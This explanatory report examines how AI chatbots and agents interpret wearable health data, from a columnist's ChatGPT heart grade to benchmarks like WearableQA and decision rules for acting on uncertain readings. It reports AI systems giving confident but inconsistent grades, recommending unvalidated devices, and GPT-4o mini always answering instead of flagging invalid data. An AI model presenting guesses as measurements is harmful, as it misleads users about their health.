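In January 2026, a Washington Post columnist connected ten years of his Apple Watch data to ChatGPT Health, a new version of OpenAI's chatbot that reads fitness and medical records. The data included 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran his column, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

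He first asked for recommendations and warning signs. ChatGPT praised his sleep and activity but advised him to see his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, it gave him an F. He questioned the grade, and ChatGPT replied that it was a rough estimate based only on device data and that his medical records would help. He connected those too, and the grade rose to a D.

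The columnist's doctor disagreed with the F. The doctor said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless".

Topol objected mainly to the evidence ChatGPT relied on. ChatGPT had the columnist's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, yet it based much of its negative assessment on the watch's estimate of VO2 max. The column cites independent research in which Apple's estimates were too low by an average of 13%, so a true value of 40 would appear as about 35. ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, which Topol considered too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgement. The columnist's doctor ordered a blood test for lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease, which neither ChatGPT nor Anthropic's chatbot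 Claude had suggested.

The grade also changed when he repeated the question, rising to a C and then ranging from F to B over further attempts. Between conversations, ChatGPT lost track of his age, his gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left out blood tests it could access. Claude first gave him a C, then grades between a C and a B− when he asked again. It graded his VO2 max a D+ and also treated the estimate with too little doubt.

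OpenAI told the columnist that it could not reproduce such wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and that it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that chatbot outputs inherently vary.

When the columnist asked for a chart of his resting heart rate, he saw large jumps each time he had bought a new Apple Watch. ChatGPT treated the jumps as information about his health. Apple said it keeps improving its measurements, which could explain them. The increase that ChatGPT had told him to discuss with his doctor may have been one of these jumps, though the column doesn't establish this. An agent could have checked the device records, as described earlier, to see whether the jumps coincided with changes of watch or software.

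One person's test is enough to show that at least some of the grades were wrong, even without a medical examination, because an F and a B can't both be right for the same heart. The test also shows that a chatbot can miss a change of device that its user spots on a chart.

The column can't show how often either failure happens. It gives the range of grades but not how many times he asked or how often each grade appeared. If he asked 20 times and got 18 Cs, one F and one B, the range would be the same as if the grades were spread evenly. The two doctors knew the chatbot's verdict before they gave theirs. Medicine also has no standard way of grading a heart from A to F, so several doctors might have chosen different letters too. He didn't wear the old and new watches at the same time, so a few of the jumps could reflect real changes in his heart rate.

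An agent could make the grade more stable by asking the model ten times and taking the median answer. That would reduce the random error but not the bias, because all ten answers would be based on the same low VO2 max. A stable D would arguably be worse than a grade that keeps changing, because a user who sees the grade change can at least tell that something is wrong.

The columnist had better results with narrower requests. He liked ChatGPT's plots and its answers to questions such as how his activity had changed after he had children. Answering those questions requires a calculation from the record, while grading his heart also requires judging which measurements to trust. Both chatbots graded his heart, although they refused to estimate the age at which he might die.

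### Scores on 200 real records

WearableQA, the test that Lee and colleagues built at Meta and two Korean universities, covers far more people. It has 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real users, each with up to 500 days of daily measurements. The model also gets the user's age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity, and for some questions, results for 17 blood markers. Every question has ten options, so random guessing scores about 10%.

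About two-thirds of the questions require calculation, such as counting how often a measure left its usual range or finding which two measures are most closely correlated. The rest ask what a pattern implies for health. A program works out each correct answer from the user's data, based on either published research or a pattern that Lee and colleagues found in a larger group of users. They kept a pattern only if it was strong and passed several checks. In one check, they recalculated the pattern after shuffling the users to estimate how often such a pattern would appear by chance.

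Fourteen models scored between 19.6% and 72.9%. The table shows some of them, with all figures in percent:

| Model | Overall | Calculation | Health meaning | Pairs related by definition | Pairs that need the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.9 | 75.4 | 67.8 | 98.2 | 94.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 66.3 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2 | 45.0 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6 | 47.5 | 56.8 | 87.8 | 36.3 |
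| Gemma 4 26B | 42.5 | 33.8 | 59.8 | 69.8 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.6 | 13.6 | 31.7 | 18.8 | 5.8 |

All but one of the 14 models were better at explaining what health data meant than at calculating from it. They could often explain what falling heart-rate variability might mean, but were less reliable at determining whether it had fallen. This is a problem for users because an explanation can be medically sound even when the trend it explains isn't in the data.

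The last two columns show whether a model uses the data or relies on prior assumptions. Steps and active calories rise together almost by definition, so a model can label them as strongly linked without using the data. The link between resting heart rate and stress level differs from person to person, so the model has to find it in the record. Lee and colleagues chose pairs whose links were equally strong in the data, yet GPT-5.4 scored 63.2% on the predictable pairs and 15.0% on those that vary by person.

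That gap rests on 102 questions of the first kind and only 29 of the second. The published percentages match the midpoints of 95% confidence intervals, which in a small sample lie closer to 50% than the raw score does. For k correct answers out of n, the midpoint is

(k + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84)

With 3 correct out of 29, this gives 4.92 ÷ 32.84, or 15.0%. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to have got 3 of the 29 right, about as many as expected from guessing. Although the sample is small, the gap between 3 of 29 and roughly 65 of 102 is much too wide to be due to chance.

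The weakness does not affect every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost equally well on both kinds of pair, and so did Gemma 4 26B, a much weaker model overall. A developer therefore needs to test whether the particular model used in an agent replaces a user's data with general expectations, because the model's overall score doesn't show this.

### What code improves

When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5.4 use Python on the same data, its overall score rose from 51.2% to 71.3%. Its score rose from 45.0% to 72.9% on calculation questions, but only from 63.5% to 68.1% on questions about what the data meant for health. The model already had most of the medical knowledge it needed, but it had been calculating statistics on thousands of numbers without running code.

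Presenting the data differently helped much less. The best plain-text layout scored 51.5%, and a table with added summary statistics scored 51.9%. Replacing the numbers with plots lowered the score to 36.6% or less. An agent that judges trends from charts could therefore do worse than one that reads the numbers.

An agent's accuracy also depends on how much of the user's history it retrieves. When Lee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the recent period, its accuracy on questions that required a personal baseline, such as whether a reading was unusual for this user, dropped from 75.9% to 39.8%. Its accuracy on questions about the recent period alone hardly changed. An agent that fetches only the last month to save money may therefore answer most questions just as well but be bad at recognising an abnormal reading.

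OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests, and scores go out of date quickly. Google's score rose from 50.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lowest scores in the table are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent can do, but they are still relevant to small models that run cheaply or on a phone.

WearableQA's definition of a correct answer is a more lasting limitation. Lee and colleagues emphasise that the records contain real device noise, but the program that produces the answers treats the records as accurate. One rule counts resting heart rate as elevated when it is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the user's average for the past 28 days. If a new watch reads 6 beats per minute higher than the old one, and the user's readings normally vary with a standard deviation of 3, the jump is 2 standard deviations. The correct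 answer is then that heart rate is elevated, and a model gets no credit for attributing the jump to the watch.

The scoring doesn't reward caution either. Lee and colleagues discarded cases in which the answer from a user's data was ambiguous, and they counted an empty response as wrong. A perfect score would show that a model can calculate and interpret what is in the record, but an agent with that score might still have failed the Washington Post columnist.

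### A heart rate for every window

Most of these systems start with numbers that a watch has already calculated. Guardian Angel, the system in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs*, gives the language model the raw signal instead. Its screenless wristband, which costs $12.72 in parts, collects light and motion data in four-second bursts. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, receives the samples as long lists of numbers and returns a heart rate, a blood oxygen level and an activity. Other models use these results to write advice on WhatsApp.

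The developers, at Lahore University of Management Sciences, compared this with an open-source program that detects pulse peaks and withholds its answer when the signal fails a quality check. They used 1,003 windows of four seconds from a public dataset of 22 healthy people:

| Measure | Program with a quality check | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Windows with a heart rate and oxygen value | 70.29% | 100% |
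| Average heart-rate error (beats/min) | 22.49 | 11.96 |
| Average oxygen error (points) | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Activity identified correctly | 32.80% | 38.48% |

The program's heart-rate error is averaged over only the 705 or so windows it accepted, while the model's is averaged over all 1,003. If the rejected windows were harder, this difference favours the program, and the model's lead on the windows both scored would be larger than in the table.

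An agent, however, needs to know how wrong the model is on the windows that the program rejected, and the developers give no separate figure for those. The overall average restricts what it could be:

0.703 × error on accepted windows + 0.297 × error on rejected windows = 11.96

The published results fit an average model error of 8 beats per minute on the accepted windows and about 21 on the rejected ones, but they also fit an average error of about 12 on both. The difference would matter a great deal to a user.

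The program was also easy to beat. Its average error was 22 beats per minute on windows that had passed its quality check, which shows that the check did not work. The short window probably added to the error, since miscounting one beat in four seconds changes the rate by 15 beats per minute. The model's error of 12 beats per minute is still about three times that of the Pixel Watch in the trial by Lambe and colleagues, though the conditions were different.

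The developers did not test a constant guess for comparison, which would show how much the signal improves the model's answers. If heart rates follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives a mean absolute error of about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so it would match the model's 11.96 if the standard deviation were 15. The test distinguished sitting, walking and running, so heart rates probably varied more than that, and the model probably beats a constant guess for heart rate.

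The oxygen result is less convincing. Healthy people usually have readings between 95% and 100%, so a program that always answered 98% would be off by at most 3 points in that range. Its average error might well be lower than the model's 1.39. The program would also answer 98% for someone whose oxygen was dangerously low, and a test on healthy people can't show whether the model would make the same mistake.

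The model identified the correct activity out of three 38.48% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. This is another reason to doubt the developers' suggestion that the model uses motion data to account for disturbances in the pulse signal. It may still use the motion data in some way that doesn't help it name the activity.

### The case for answering every time

The prompt told GPT-4o mini to return "N/A" if the data were invalid. It never did in 1,003 windows, including the roughly 298 that the other program rejected. The same prompt asked for the values "you think it represents", which may have encouraged it to guess. The recordings came from people wearing the sensor, so they don't show what the model would return for a band lying on a table.

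Guardian Angel's developers present its 100% coverage, meaning that it gives some answer in every case, as an advantage. They argue that gaps break the continuity of the record and make users lose trust, especially with cheap sensors that often produce noisy signals. They distinguish coverage from accuracy, and they call Guardian Angel a wellness aid and say that people must not use its values for diagnosis or treatment. For someone who can't afford a better device and wants a rough idea of their heart rate through the day, an approximate value may be more useful than nothing.

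Twenty university students tested the system by wearing the band for four days. On a five-point scale, their average ratings rose from 2.15 to 3.85 for how mindful they were of their heart rate, from 3.05 to 3.60 for how well they understood health data, and from 3.25 to 3.80 for trust in AI. The study had no comparison group, and inaccurate readings can make users feel better informed as easily as accurate ones.

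One student concluded that their own judgement was "quite wrong" after the band reported a surprisingly high heart rate. The band's average error was 12 beats per minute, so the band may have been wrong instead. The main problem with filling every gap is that the user sees measured values and guesses in the same form and cannot tell which to believe.

Guardian Angel also combines these values with the user's history to decide whether a message is urgent, and it sent the students 1,976 recommendations in the four days. If the model fills a bad window with a typical value, it can hide a real emergency, and if it guesses too high, it can cause a false alarm. If it left the window blank, the agent could at least ask the user to sit still while it measures again.

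Instead of choosing between a number and a gap, the agent could keep the continuous record on the screen, mark estimates from windows of poor-quality data in a different colour, and exclude them from urgent messages. This would preserve much of what the developers want, but they would first have to show that the model, or a separate quality check, can identify those windows.

Like ChatGPT's heart grades, Guardian Angel's heart rate estimates could change if the model analyzed the same four seconds of data again. The developers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its output, to 1.3, a high setting for a measurement. A lower temperature would make the answers more repeatable, though not necessarily more accurate.

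### Failed tools and false readings

VitalAgent's language model receives no raw signal, only the results of the tools it chooses. Most of the 29 tools are programs that calculate measures such as heart rate, rhythm or signal quality. Zhu and colleagues tested VitalAgent on 1,305 questions from four public datasets of heart and pulse recordings. It correctly answered 86.0% of questions about the current moment, such as whether the heart rhythm was irregular, and 55.7% of questions about a longer period. The best of the other systems reached 54.5% and 30.0%.

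One comparison in the study shows how much an agent depends on its inputs. Health-LLM, the older design with precomputed statistics, answered 49.9% of the questions about the current moment when it used values, such as heart rate, that software had estimated from the signal. It answered 78.4% when Zhu and colleagues gave it the datasets' reference values instead. The language model and the questions were the same, so the reference values account for the improvement.

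Running Python doesn't always help. In the same test, PHIA, an agent that writes and runs its own code, came last with 20.2%. Zhu and colleagues explain that its designers meant it for richer daily records with steps and calories, while this test gave it a few estimates from short heart recordings. Code helped GPT-5.4 in WearableQA because the answers were in the table, but code can't recover information that an earlier step left out.

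VitalAgent checks its evidence before it replies. It makes sure that every planned tool returned a result, that the result contains the expected fields and that the tools don't contradict each other. If something is missing, the model makes a new plan. To test this, Zhu and colleagues replaced some tool results with error messages for 240 questions:

| Share of tool calls that failed | Accuracy with checks | Accuracy without checks |
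|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 80% |
| 15% | 78% | 75% |
| 30% | 78% | 71% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% |

The checks help when tools fail, but each of these failures came with a field showing that the tool had not succeeded, and the underlying heart signal was unchanged. When a strap is loose, the tool runs normally and returns a plausible but wrong heart rate with no error message. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover noisy or missing signals.

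The contradiction check could catch some of these cases, for example if two tools estimate different heart rates. But both tools usually work from the same recording, so a disturbance can mislead them in the same way. In 75.4% of the questions VitalAgent got wrong in the main test, every tool had run successfully. Only some of those errors came from the signal, since the model also added up values wrongly or lacked a suitable tool. A check for failed tools would have missed all of them.

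Zhu and colleagues also tried a language model as a judge of alerts. They used 90.2 hours of recordings with 47 episodes of atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter. A detector that combined a neural network with rules about beat intervals sent a new alert during 12 of the episodes. Adding the judge raised this to 15, but it also raised alerts outside any episode from 3.4 to 3.9 an hour, and the team found no clear net benefit.

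The design made an increase likely because the judge could make an alert more urgent, which could trigger a new message, but could not cancel an alert that the detector had confirmed. This restriction protects the user from a model that wrongly dismisses a real episode, but it also kept the judge from discounting a doubtful alarm, as a clinician often does.

The results do not show how much the language model contributes. The questions follow fixed templates, and Zhu and colleagues note that simple rules might choose the right tools just as well. When they replaced the model's tool choices with random ones, accuracy on questions about the current moment dropped from 86.0% to 70.1%. This shows that the choice of tools matters, but random selection is a weak baseline.

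### Advice about a second device

An agent that doubts a reading can ask the user to measure again with a better device. For blood pressure, that usually means a home cuff, and a user without one may ask the agent which to buy. *Don't Trust AI For Blood Pressure Monitor Recommendations, Study Warns* (Thompson, 2026) reports on an October study in which three of four leading AI tools often suggested unvalidated devices.

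The New Hampshire Medical Society's *Technology and the Evolving Approach to Blood Pressure Self Management* refers readers to the US Validated Device Listing, whose criteria call for documentation of independent testing by a qualified third party or in peer-reviewed publications. A cuff that isn't on the list may still be accurate, but the user has less reason to trust its readings.

An agent that recommends an inaccurate device to check a wearable's reading can make the result less reliable. Suppose a watch suggests high blood pressure and the agent recommends an unvalidated cuff that reads 10 mmHg too low. The user's true systolic pressure is 145, the cuff shows 135, and the agent wrongly concludes that the watch was mistaken. It will probably keep relying on the cuff after that. An agent can avoid much of this risk by looking up the cuff in a current list of validated devices before recommending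 it, because a language model can name products that nobody has tested.

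## How doubt about a reading should limit action

A reading can pass every check described so far and still be wrong, so an agent needs a rule for acting on evidence it can't fully trust. An action gate permits an action only when the data meet stated conditions. Requiring near certainty is sensible before changing a drug dose but far too strict before asking someone whether they are all right. Decision theory offers a way to set each gate. The agent estimates the probability of the event and compares it with a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

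### From an alert to a probability

The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. The prior odds describe how common the event is before any alert. The agent multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the alert sounds during real events with how often it sounds when nothing is wrong:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

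posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

probability = posterior odds ÷ (1 + posterior odds)

A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. Its likelihood ratio has to come from cases where the first alert had already sounded, because evidence that looks strong on its own can add almost nothing if it has the same cause as the alert.

### The threshold for acting

Let C_false be the cost of acting when nothing is wrong, and C_missed the cost of failing to act on a real event. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_missed. The two are equal at

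threshold = C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

Acting has a lower expected harm than not acting when the probability that the problem is real is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful a false positive is compared with a miss. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example in which a false positive is four times as harmful as a miss, so the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%.

Doctors weigh harms in a similar way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends this threshold for treatment to other decisions, such as referring a patient to a higher level of care, which resembles an agent's decision to call someone.

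*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version of the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is how much treatment helps a person who has the disease and H is how much it harms a person who doesn't. C_missed should therefore include only the harm that acting would have prevented. A message to a relative two hours away prevents less harm than a message to a neighbour, so if a false alarm does the same harm in both cases, the probability must be higher to justify messaging the relative.

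Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of blood clots but seriously harms 2% of the people who take it, and the two harms are equally bad. (These numbers are invented.) If an agent predicts the clot itself, the drug is worthwhile above a risk of

0.02 ÷ 0.80 = 2.5%

If the agent instead predicts a disease that leads to a clot in 10% of untreated patients, the threshold for the disease is

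0.02 ÷ (0.80 × 0.10) = 25%

An agent that compared a 10% risk of a clot with the 25% threshold would withhold a drug that prevents eight clots for every two people it harms. Djulbegovic and colleagues also adjust the threshold for the patient's values. If a patient considers the drug's harm twice as bad as a clot, both thresholds double.

The formula also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that a fixed threshold no longer guarantees an error rate when probabilities are overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that calibrated confidence is difficult to obtain when language models use tools, as most health agents do. An agent shouldn't compare a model's stated confidence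 of 90% with a threshold until someone has checked how often answers given with that confidence are right.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A watch checks one window of data a day for a sudden collapse, which happens to a wearer on 1 day in 100,000. The alert sounds in 70% of real collapses and in 0.1% of windows without one, so its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity 0.999. Missing a real collapse costs 100 times as much as a needless call for help:

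threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

The alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.001, or 700:

0.00001 × 700 = 0.007, a probability of about 0.7%

About 143 of every 144 alerts are false, even though the detector is right in 99.9% of ordinary windows. The chance that an alert is real is below the threshold for calling, so the agent shouldn't call yet.

The agent can ask the wearer to tap the screen. Suppose that 98% of people who have collapsed don't respond, compared with 5% of people with a false alarm. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.98 ÷ 0.05, or 19.6:

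0.007 × 19.6 ≈ 0.137, a probability of about 12%

The agent should now call. About seven in eight of these calls would be unnecessary, but with these stakes, the benefit of the one needed call far outweighs the harm of the other seven.

Among 10 million wearers, about 100 would collapse each day. The alert would sound for 70 of them and for about 10,000 other people. Asking the wearer before calling for help would reduce the needless calls to about 500 but miss one or two of the 70 real collapses.

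### When two checks fail together

Now suppose that 20% of windows come from a watch that is off the wrist, perhaps in a bag. It raises an alarm in 1% of those windows and never gets a reply. An alert followed by silence can then arise in three ways:

| Situation | Calculation | Chance per window |
|---|---|---|
| Real collapse, watch worn | 0.8 × 0.00001 × 0.70 × 0.98 | 0.0000055 |
| False alarm, watch worn | 0.8 × 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.00004 |
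| Watch off the wrist | 0.2 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.002 |

The probability of a collapse is the first number divided by the sum of all three, or about 0.3%. The agent should not call.

The average false-alarm rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.28%. That increase alone wouldn't have changed the decision. If silence still multiplied the odds by 19.6, the agent could tolerate a false-alarm rate of almost 1.4%. But a watch nobody is wearing causes both the alert and the silence. About 73% of false alarms now go unanswered instead of 5%, so silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

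A developer can find such shared failures by counting how often silence follows a false alarm in everyday use, including when nobody is wearing the watch. If a wear sensor removed 90% of the off-wrist windows and no real collapses, the probability would rise to about 2% and the agent should call. But a fall can knock a watch loose, so the developer would have to test whether the wear sensor discards real collapses.

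*Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same artefact can weaken two atrial fibrillation detectors. One is a neural network that takes 25 seconds of pulse signal as input, and the other uses measures of beat irregularity and a signal-quality score. Both were trained on wrist recordings from 34 heart patients, and the researchers tested them on 260,000 simulated signals, most with an added artefact lasting 4, 8 or 12 seconds.

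When the simulated sensor slipped on the skin for 12 seconds, the network's sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.40, and the beat-based detector's fell from 0.94 to 0.63. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 22% of atrial fibrillation signals. If the network also missed everything the beat-based detector missed, the figure would be 37%. Sološenko and colleagues report each detector's results separately, so we can't tell from their study where in that range the true figure lies.

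### When another measurement is worth taking

A question or measurement is useful only if the result could change what the agent does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this into a rule for language-model agents:

value of a question = expected result after hearing the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent asks only if this value is greater than the cost of asking.

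The worked example calculates the value of asking, with losses measured relative to one needless call. Right after the alert, the best choice without asking is to do nothing, which has an expected loss of about 0.70. If the agent asks and calls only when nobody replies, needless calls add about 0.05 to the expected loss and missed collapses about 0.01. Asking therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.63, so it is worthwhile unless the interruption is more than 63% as bad as a needless call.

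If the watch is off the wrist in a fifth of windows, asking the same question doesn't help, because the agent wouldn't call either way. A tap lowers the probability, and silence raises it only to 0.3%. Checking for skin contact would be more useful.

A second reading from the same glucose sensor can be of little use, because it shares any bias in the first. A finger-stick test measures glucose independently of the sensor, so it could change the decision.

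Dong and colleagues tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But none of the tasks involved a faulty sensor. The language model also estimated both its own uncertainty and the user's likely answers, so an overconfident model would undervalue asking the user questions.

Doctors use two thresholds to decide whether to test. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains, they do nothing when a disease is improbable enough, treat without testing when it is probable enough, and test in between. In the collapse example with a worn watch, if an interruption costs 0.1, the expected cost of asking is

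0.1 + 0.05 × (1 − p) + 2 × p

Comparing this with 100 × p for doing nothing and 1 − p for calling shows that the agent should do nothing when p is below about 0.15%, ask when it is between 0.15% and 29%, and call immediately when it is above 29%. For a wearer whose daily risk of collapse is 1 in 1,000, the same alert gives a 41% probability of collapse, so the agent should call without waiting for a reply.

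### Abstaining, and what a low error rate can hide

A system abstains when it withholds an estimate or action because the input is too doubtful. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents C. K. Chow's classic rule for when to do this. If abstaining does a fraction c of the harm an error does, the system should abstain whenever the probability of the event lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it abstains between 20% and 80%. This version treats a false alarm and a missed event as equally bad, which is rarely true in health care.

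*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes abstaining because a case is ambiguous from abstaining because it is unlike the training data. An agent should respond differently to each. If a pulse recording could show either atrial fibrillation or harmless extra beats, another minute of data may show which it is. If the wearer has a condition missing from the training data, another minute from the same watch probably won't help, and the agent needs a different instrument or a person.

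Abstaining more often usually lowers the error rate on the cases that remain. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) measures this trade by coverage (the share of cases answered) and selective risk (the average error on those cases). Suppose a detector is wrong in 50 of 1,000 windows, and the 200 most doubtful windows contain 30 of those errors. If it abstains on them, its error falls from 5% to

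20 ÷ 800 = 2.5%

Coverage falls to 80%. The 2.5% excludes the other 200 windows, which may include a real collapse. A developer can make almost any detector look accurate by having it answer less often. Judging an agent that abstains requires both its coverage and the number of real events in the windows it left unanswered.

Abstaining can also be unfair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. In the heart-rate study by Mulholland and colleagues, participants with dark skin accounted for a disproportionate share of the outliers, so an agent that abstains on such readings would probably also give them fewer answers.

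### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new estimate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version. The developer keeps some cases with known answers out of training, then sorts the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. For a 95% range with n cases, the developer takes the error at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 comparisons between a watch and a cuff, this is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 18 mmHg, a new watch reading of 135 gets a range of 117 to 153.

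The method works because a new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95. It doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve, and even a bad model produces a valid range, though a wide one. But the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A new case from a different watch or a sicker group of people could break this condition.

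For a yes-or-no question, the method returns a set of answers that the data can't rule out. If the set contains both answers or neither, the system can abstain. Sološenko and colleagues designed their sets to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer. Discarding uncertain results removed 36% to 64% of the beat-based detector's false positives, but only 6% to 12% of the network's.

This approach worked poorly when the sensor slipped. The network missed 60% of atrial fibrillation signals with a 12-second slip, yet it marked only 6% of all signals with that slip as uncertain, compared with about 3% of clean signals. The beat-based detector marked 34% of the signals with the slip as uncertain. Sološenko and colleagues had set the limits using only clean signals, so the 90% guarantee didn't apply to disturbed ones.

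One proposal is to run both detectors and switch to the network when the beat-based detector is uncertain and artefacts fill much of the signal. The average results support this for 12 seconds of poor skin contact, when the network had higher sensitivity and specificity than the beat-based detector. For a 12-second slip, the network had lower sensitivity and specificity, so an agent that trusted the more confident detector would often trust the worse one. These averages include signals on which the agent would not switch, so the proposal needs a direct test.

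### What the guarantee leaves out

The 95% in the blood-pressure example, like limits of agreement, describes a whole group and not each person in it. Barber and colleagues point out that a method could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still reach 95% overall by being right more often for older patients.

Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee each individual a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value, unless its ranges are infinitely wide on average. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Barber and colleagues prove that even guaranteeing 95% for every possible group that makes up a tenth of users requires ranges essentially no narrower than giving everyone 99.5% ranges, which would usually be too wide to be useful.

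If a developer has enough data on each group, they can promise coverage for a few groups chosen in advance, such as age bands. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that some applied studies wrongly describe ordinary conformal ranges as "personalized". An agent would make the same mistake if it told a user there was a 95% chance that their own blood pressure lay between 117 and 153.

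The guarantee can also fail when conditions change. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) explains that some corrections require knowing how the data have shifted, information that is usually missing for time series. An agent is unlikely to have it when a user falls ill or buys a new watch.

In *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to estimate blood pressure from PPG, then tested their accuracy and stated uncertainty on four datasets from other sources. For one kind of network, the average systolic error rose from 12.8 mmHg on data like its training data to 19.3 mmHg on recordings from people with cardiovascular disease, but its stated uncertainty rose only from 10.9 to 12.6 mmHg. If errors follow a bell curve, an uncertainty of 12.6 mmHg implies an average error of about 10 mmHg, roughly half the actual error.

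Combining five separately trained networks helped. The average error on the same recordings was 16.8 mmHg, and disagreement between the networks rose from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg, which was a much clearer sign that the data were unfamiliar. Conformal adjustment often improved the ranges further but left them less reliable than on familiar data. The new recordings also lasted only 2.1 seconds, compared with 10 seconds in training, so illness may explain only part of the decline.

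A safety guarantee that holds on average can still allow dangerous actions. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 950 are harmless log entries and 50 are dose changes, a guarantee that 95% of all decisions are safe would allow every dose change to be wrong. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guarantee that applies separately to each type of action. In experiments on two real datasets, this method greatly reduced errors for individual actions, but it may make the agent fall back on a safe default more often.

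An agent also has to turn a range into an action. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) describes a cautious rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose someone's glucose could be anywhere from 60 to 100 mg/dL. The worst result of eating some sugar is a mild rise, while the worst result of waiting is an untreated low, so under this rule the agent should advise sugar. But Hullman and colleagues note that a conformal set doesn't indicate how credible each value in it is. The rule gives 60 full weight even if that value is extremely unlikely. When an agent has calibrated probabilities, the cost threshold uses more of the available information than the worst-case rule does.

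*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which limits the average loss instead of the share of prediction ranges that miss the true value. A developer could assign different losses to missed events, false alarms and abstentions. The limit would still apply only to the average loss and would still require exchangeable data.

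### A limit on the probability of harm

An agent often has several explanations for a reading and doesn't know which is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose judging an action by the most pessimistic explanation that is still plausible:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible explanation

Here is an invented example for an insulin dose based on a glucose sensor:

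| Explanation | Probability of explanation | Probability of harm from the dose |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor works | 90% | 0.1% |
| The sensor reads somewhat high | 9% | 5% |
| The sensor is badly faulty | 1% | 40% |

The average probability of harm is 0.94%, so a gate with a 1% limit would permit the dose. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the explanations by probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for it and all likelier explanations. With α = 5%, the first two remain. Under the second, the probability of harm is 5%, which is above the limit, so the gate blocks the dose. If a finger-stick test ruled out a sensor that reads too high, the gate could then permit the dose.

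A smaller α makes the limit more trustworthy but blocks more actions. For the limit to hold with 90% probability, α must be less than a tenth of the probability that the agent initially gave to the true explanation. If the true explanation is a manufacturing fault that the agent gave a 1% probability, α must be below 0.1%. At that α, the badly faulty sensor in this example would count as plausible, and the estimated harm would rise to 40%. If the agent never considered such a fault, the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

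Bengio and colleagues tested this approach in 10,000 rounds of a simulated game in which an excessive reward caused an explosion. With a very small α, the gate prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With α near 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The researchers list preventing excessive caution as an open problem.

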